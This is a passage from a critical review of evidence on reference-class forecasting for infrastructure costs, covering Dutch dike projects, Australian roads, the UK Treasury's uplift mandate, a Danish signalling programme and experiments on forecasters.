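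Natarajan (2022) combined RCF with gradient-boosted regression trees to forecast offshore oil and gas megaprojects. Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the combination produced more accurate cost and schedule forecasts, but they do not say whether Natarajan tested it on projects left out of the training data. This matters because boosted trees can fit the projects they were trained on almost perfectly and still forecast new ones badly.

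Zani, Adey and Carroll (2024) and Zani and Adey (2025) proposed weighted RCF, which gives more weight to more relevant past projects. For example, if three projects overran by 10%, 20% and 60%, the plain average is 30%, but with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it falls to 23%. When data on comparable whole projects are unavailable, the method uses cost deviations in individual work packages instead. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the first empirical study found that weighting gave more certain and more conservative estimates. Such estimates can still be inaccurate, for example if the range is so narrow that final costs often fall outside it.

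Some other hybrids have not been tested on real outcomes. Cantarelli and colleagues note that Bordley (2014) tested a combination of RCF and a model-based forecast on simulated decisions, and that Garbuio and Gheno (2023) tested a method for grouping projects on synthetic data. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real projects meet those assumptions.

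The clearest test on projects outside the reference class is Bodt's (2024) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Enhancing Cost Forecasting Accuracy for Flood Protection Projects*. Bodt took 43 dike reinforcements from an earlier Dutch flood-protection programme as the reference class and forecast the costs of 28 projects in its successor. He used regression to estimate how strongly factors such as soil type, nearby buildings and protected nature areas affected costs, then weighted the factors accordingly when matching new dikes with past ones.

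The table compares the two versions on measures that don't depend on the unit of cost. The symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual cost. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a method's average error by a naive forecast's average error, so a score above 1 means the naive forecast was more accurate.

| Measure | Plain RCF | Regression-weighted RCF |
|---|---|---|
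| Symmetric MAPE, cost per km | 55.7% | 20.4% |
| Symmetric MAPE, total cost | 48.8% | 18.9% |
| MASE, cost per km | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| MASE, total cost | 2.67 | 1.15 |
| R², cost per km | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| R², total cost | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Weighting cut the percentage errors by more than half on projects outside the reference class, which is a large gain. But both versions did worse than the naive forecast on the MASE, and plain RCF did much worse. Bodt correctly described the weighted version's scores as near the benchmark, but a method that requires interviews, regression and a project database should do better than a naive forecast.

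Bodt also forecast the cost of a dike directly, whereas RCF normally corrects a planner's estimate. The plain version therefore did not use the planner's knowledge of the particular dike, which may partly explain its poor scores. Bodt found that the weighted model seemed to predict a portfolio's total cost better than the cost of a single project, as one would expect when errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model is therefore more useful to the national programme, which has to budget for reinforcements until 2050, than to a water board planning its next dike.

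## What happened when people and agencies used the method

Three studies cover agencies that set real budgets with RCF or a version of it: an Australian road authority, the UK government and the Danish railway agency. Their results are harder to interpret than those of back-tests because a budget can influence the cost it is compared with. A manager with money left over may spend it, and a sponsor who expects an uplift may submit a lower estimate.

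### An Australian road authority

*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) examined a state road authority that blended RCF with fixed contingency. Under its 2001 manual, estimators added 10% to 20% to a detailed estimate and 20% to 35% to an earlier concept estimate. The authority took these ranges from its own past projects, as in RCF, but estimators chose the figure within the range and could go outside it if they gave reasons. They also had to check each estimate against the costs of similar past work.

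Liu and colleagues compared the detailed estimates with the final costs, adjusting both for construction inflation. They then compared the results with those of two other groups. One was projects by Australian construction companies that had probably used a fixed contingency. The other was Sydney water projects that had used risk-based estimating (RBE), which simulates the risk in each cost component. The last two rows of the table are separate calculations based on the published averages and standard deviations, and the final row assumes that errors follow a bell curve. For the RCF blend, that assumption puts 25% of projects over budget, the same share that Liu and colleagues reported.

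| Measure | RCF blend | Conventional | RBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 36 | 38 | 11 |
| Average error (minus means under budget) | −9.71% | +3.88% | −3.49% |
| Standard deviation | 14.48 points | 10.09 points | 5.95 points |
| RMSE | 17 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| Estimated share over budget | 25% | 65% | 28% |

The RMSE combines bias and spread. For the blend it is √(9.71² + 14.48²), or about 17 points, the largest of the three. The authority's projects seldom overran, but the reason was generous budgets rather than accurate forecasts. Tuning the contingency better would not have brought the blend's error down to the conventional group's, because the blend's spread alone was larger than that group's total error.

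Liu and colleagues nevertheless called the blend more accurate than the conventional approach because its projects were more likely to finish under budget than over it. That makes the budgets safer, but not more accurate. Cantarelli and colleagues repeat the claim in their review. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the tendency to overestimate and warned that persistent underspending can crowd out other projects. If all projects were the same size, an average underspend of 9.71% would tie up A$97m of every A$1bn, enough for about two of the authority's typical projects.

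RBE projects went over budget about as rarely as the authority's projects, but their average underspend was little more than a third as large. Their errors varied less, so they needed a smaller margin. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a similar result from a later study of Saudi infrastructure by Allahaim, Liu and Kong. In that study, a contingency model that allowed for individual risks had a lower average overrun and less variance than either RCF or the blend.

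But the three Australian groups were very different. The conventional figures came from a questionnaire that the researchers sent to 200 project managers in 1999 and 2000, and only 41 replied. The managers reported their own percentage errors, and if the client had agreed to a new budget during the project, they measured the error from that budget. Both probably made the conventional estimates look more accurate than they were. The researchers also didn't ask how the managers had estimated costs, so Liu and colleagues inferred that they had used a fixed contingency, because RCF was probably not yet in use in Australia.

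The RBE group was small and unusually consistent. In *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating*, Napier and Liu (2008) chose 11 water projects that a single team had estimated, and they excluded projects with numerous and significant scope changes. The ranking by RMSE therefore doesn't show that either rival would have beaten the blend on the same roads.

Liu and colleagues also compared the blend with an average overrun of 34.7% in earlier research, and called the improvement remarkable. That average gives equal weight to 16 sets of projects, many of which cover mines or railways and some of which have fewer than ten projects. Weighted by the number of projects, the average falls to about 21%. The largest set of road projects, with 610, overran by only 7.9%.

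### British projects before and after the mandate

The UK Treasury made RCF mandatory for large projects in 2003, a year before the transport uplifts appeared. Park studied 39 British and 68 American transport projects that cost more than $100m each, all approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the mandate to 5% after it.

Larger budgets alone could have produced this fall. A project with an estimate of £100m and a final cost of £138m overruns by 38%. With a budget of £131m, the same project overruns by about 5%. Adding a fixed contingency of about 31% to every budget would therefore have lowered the average just as much, without changing what any project cost. More realistic totals are useful to a government, and an uplift is meant to provide them, but the lower average doesn't show that anyone became better at predicting which projects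 would overrun.

The 38% comes from *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), a study of 50 projects. The Treasury commissioned it from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Park used this figure because the government no longer held the older records. Mott MacDonald measured traditionally procured projects from an early business case, whereas Park measured from the approval of construction, after full design. Since Mott MacDonald found that estimates become less optimistic as a project advances, some of the fall would probably have appeared without RCF.

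For privately financed projects, Mott MacDonald did measure overruns from the full business case, and the average was 1%. Park found an average of 9% for such projects after the mandate. Neither figure is reliable, because the groups had only 11 and eight projects. Mott MacDonald also counted only the extra capital payments made by the public client. Still, the 1% average suggests that the stage of the estimate can matter a lot.

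The kinds of projects differed too. Roads made up 35 of Park's 39 British projects. In the earlier study, only four of the 39 traditionally procured projects were roads, and 20 were prisons, hospitals or power stations. This may not explain much of the fall, because the three ordinary road schemes in the earlier study overran by 44% on average. A more serious problem is that optimism was already declining before 2003, which Mott MacDonald attributed to risk management, more careful project definition and closer cost monitoring. In a before-and-after comparison, any continuation of that trend looks like an effect of RCF.

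Park used the American projects to allow for such changes over time. American agencies had not adopted RCF. They relied on Monte Carlo simulation and budgeted at P70, whereas Britain budgeted at P50. The RMSE in the table is a separate calculation from Park's averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | UK, with RCF | US, without RCF |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Target share within budget | 50% | 70% |
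| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |
| Median overrun | −5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 39.7 points | 27.2 points |
| RMSE | 40 points | 28 points |

The share of projects that stayed within budget was 12 percentage points above target in Britain and 17 points below target in the US. Most of this 29-point gap arose because the US target was 20 points higher. The actual shares differed by only nine points, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size.

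The British result could also have come from ordinary P50 budgets. If every project had exactly a 50% chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of the 39 would do so about 10% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for how few American projects stayed within their P70 budgets (p = 0.002). The study's strongest finding is therefore that the American P70 budgets were too low. The comparison gives some support to RCF, because British projects stayed within budget about as often as intended, while American projects did so less often than intended.

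But the British budgets were typically further from the final costs. Individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and the RMSE was 40 points, compared with 28 in the US. When Park recalculated the British budgets at the higher P70 level to match the US ones, the RMSE was still 36 points. Cantarelli and colleagues cite Park as finding RCF more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation, which is true of the average error and calibration but not of the typical distance between budget and cost.

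The study has no data on American overruns from before 2003, so Park couldn't measure how much they changed over the same period. Park relied instead on *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004), which found no significant difference between British and American projects. That makes the US a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't rule out other changes in British budgeting after 2003.

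### A Danish signalling programme

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) concluded from a single large project that RCF does not make estimates more accurate. Rail Net Denmark, which manages the country's railway infrastructure, used RCF to set the budget for replacing all its signalling systems, and the Danish Parliament granted it 23.6 billion kroner in January 2009. Work went to plan at first, but in November 2015 the agency announced that the project was harder than expected, and its chief executive, chief financial officer and programme director soon resigned. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project's goals.

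A reserve exists to cover extra costs, so spending it does not in itself mean that the forecast failed. The reduced ambitions are a bigger problem, because a project that stays close to its budget by delivering less has an overrun that a comparison of budgeted and final costs won't reveal. A cost uplift also does not correct the schedule, which slipped by nine years.

Themsen explained the failure with actor–network theory, a sociological approach that treats an estimate as the product of the people, organisations and tools involved in making it. On this view, nobody can remove bias from an estimate, because it depends on the interests and choices behind it. Reference-class forecasting does leave important choices to people, including which past projects to use and how much risk to accept.

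But this case can't show whether RCF makes estimates more accurate on average, because even perfectly calibrated P80 budgets are too low for one project in five. The signalling programme was also a difficult test. Few projects replace a whole country's signalling at once, so a good reference class would have been hard to find.

### Whether sponsors can cancel out the uplift

The uplift is a percentage of the sponsor's own estimate, so a sponsor can weaken it by submitting a lower figure. Suppose a road will probably cost £140m. An honest base estimate of £100m plus a 40% uplift gives the right budget of £140m. But a sponsor who fears that the government would reject a £140m road could submit £71m instead, which the uplift raises to about £100m. The road then overruns by about 40%, as it would have without RCF.

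If many sponsors did this, their projects would later enter the reference class and raise the uplift to about 96%. Honest sponsors would then get budgets that were far too large, and the others would have a reason to lower their estimates even further.

Park attributes this objection to Stephen Jenner, and to Graham Winch a related one, that managers may spend a generous contingency simply because it is available. RCF would then look more accurate than it is, because costs would rise to meet the budget. The Australian authority's average underspend of almost 10% suggests that managers don't always spend all they are given.

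Peter Love, a construction-management researcher, and his colleagues dispute the theory behind the method. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) criticised Flyvbjerg's claim that planners underestimate costs because of delusion and deception. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Love's group thinks complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting explain the underestimates better. Defenders of Flyvbjerg's account replied that statistical errors invalidated the critique.

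An uplift can correct a persistent average error whatever its cause, so RCF could work even if Love is right about the causes. The causes matter more for predicting how sponsors will respond. Sponsors who understate costs to win approval have a reason to lower their figures in response to an uplift, while estimators who make honest mistakes do not.

The method's two best-known advocates disagreed about such sponsors. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that RCF had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of inaccuracy. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that RCF should also reduce deliberate understatement if an independent agency carries out the check, because the method relies directly on the results of past projects.

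Kahneman's condition is important, but the calculation starts from the sponsor's base estimate, so the agency would have to check that estimate or make its own, as well as having the uplift checked independently. Alternatively, it could forecast directly from the costs of past projects, as Bodt did for Dutch dikes, so that the forecast would not depend on a figure the sponsor could lower.

There is only indirect evidence on whether sponsors lower their base estimates to cancel out the uplifts. If many did, the errors in base estimates should grow after a government introduces uplifts. The P50 uplift for rail instead fell between 2004 and 2020, but the newer reference class was worldwide, so the fall is weak evidence about British sponsors. The average overrun of 5% in Park's study suggests that sponsors had not cancelled out the uplifts by the time construction was approved. By then, however,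 a project has a full design, and a sponsor has less room to understate its cost than at the first business case.

### Experiments on people who make forecasts

Agency records can't separate the effect of outside data on forecasters from everything else that happens in a project, but experiments come closer. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests, one on private-equity investments and one on film revenues.

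In the private-equity test, a reference class of similar deals produced better forecasts than a few deals that the decision-maker already knew well. Project planners who recall one or two earlier projects may believe they are taking the outside view, but the projects they know well may not be typical.

The professionals also had trouble using the comparison. According to *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, an article on the financial-training website Simple Model, Lovallo had expected them to be better at forecasting their own deals, which they had researched exhaustively, especially if they could also look at similar deals. Instead, they were too optimistic about their own deals and did not properly account for the similar ones. If so, giving planners past data may not be enough, and an agency may need to apply the uplift by rule. Britain's published uplifts are closer to such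 a rule than the Australian ranges, which let the estimator choose the figure.

The film test used similarity-based forecasting, which starts with a reference class and gives more weight to the cases that experts judge most similar. This method forecast revenues better than regression models did. The result supports using comparable cases, but it does not directly test uplifts, because film forecasters predict revenue from scratch.

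In *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* (2016), Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink used a task closer to project planning to test whether the outside view could reduce three problems in software plans: allowing too little time, including too much work, and specifying features users don't need. Their earlier paper, *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development* (2013), had proposed the planning fallacy as an explanation for the unnecessary features.

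Adding an uplift to the schedule directly addresses only the first of these problems. A team that expects to need 10 months and gets 13 may fill the extra three with more features and still finish late. Outside data might help more if the team saw them before deciding what to build. Even if the team then cut features or lengthened the schedule, researchers would have to follow the software to completion to find out whether the plan had become more accurate.

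These experiments are most relevant to errors caused by honest optimism. A participant in a planning exercise has little to gain from a low estimate, but a project sponsor may need one to win approval. Even if outside data improved forecasts in every experiment, such a sponsor might still ignore the data or lower the base estimate.
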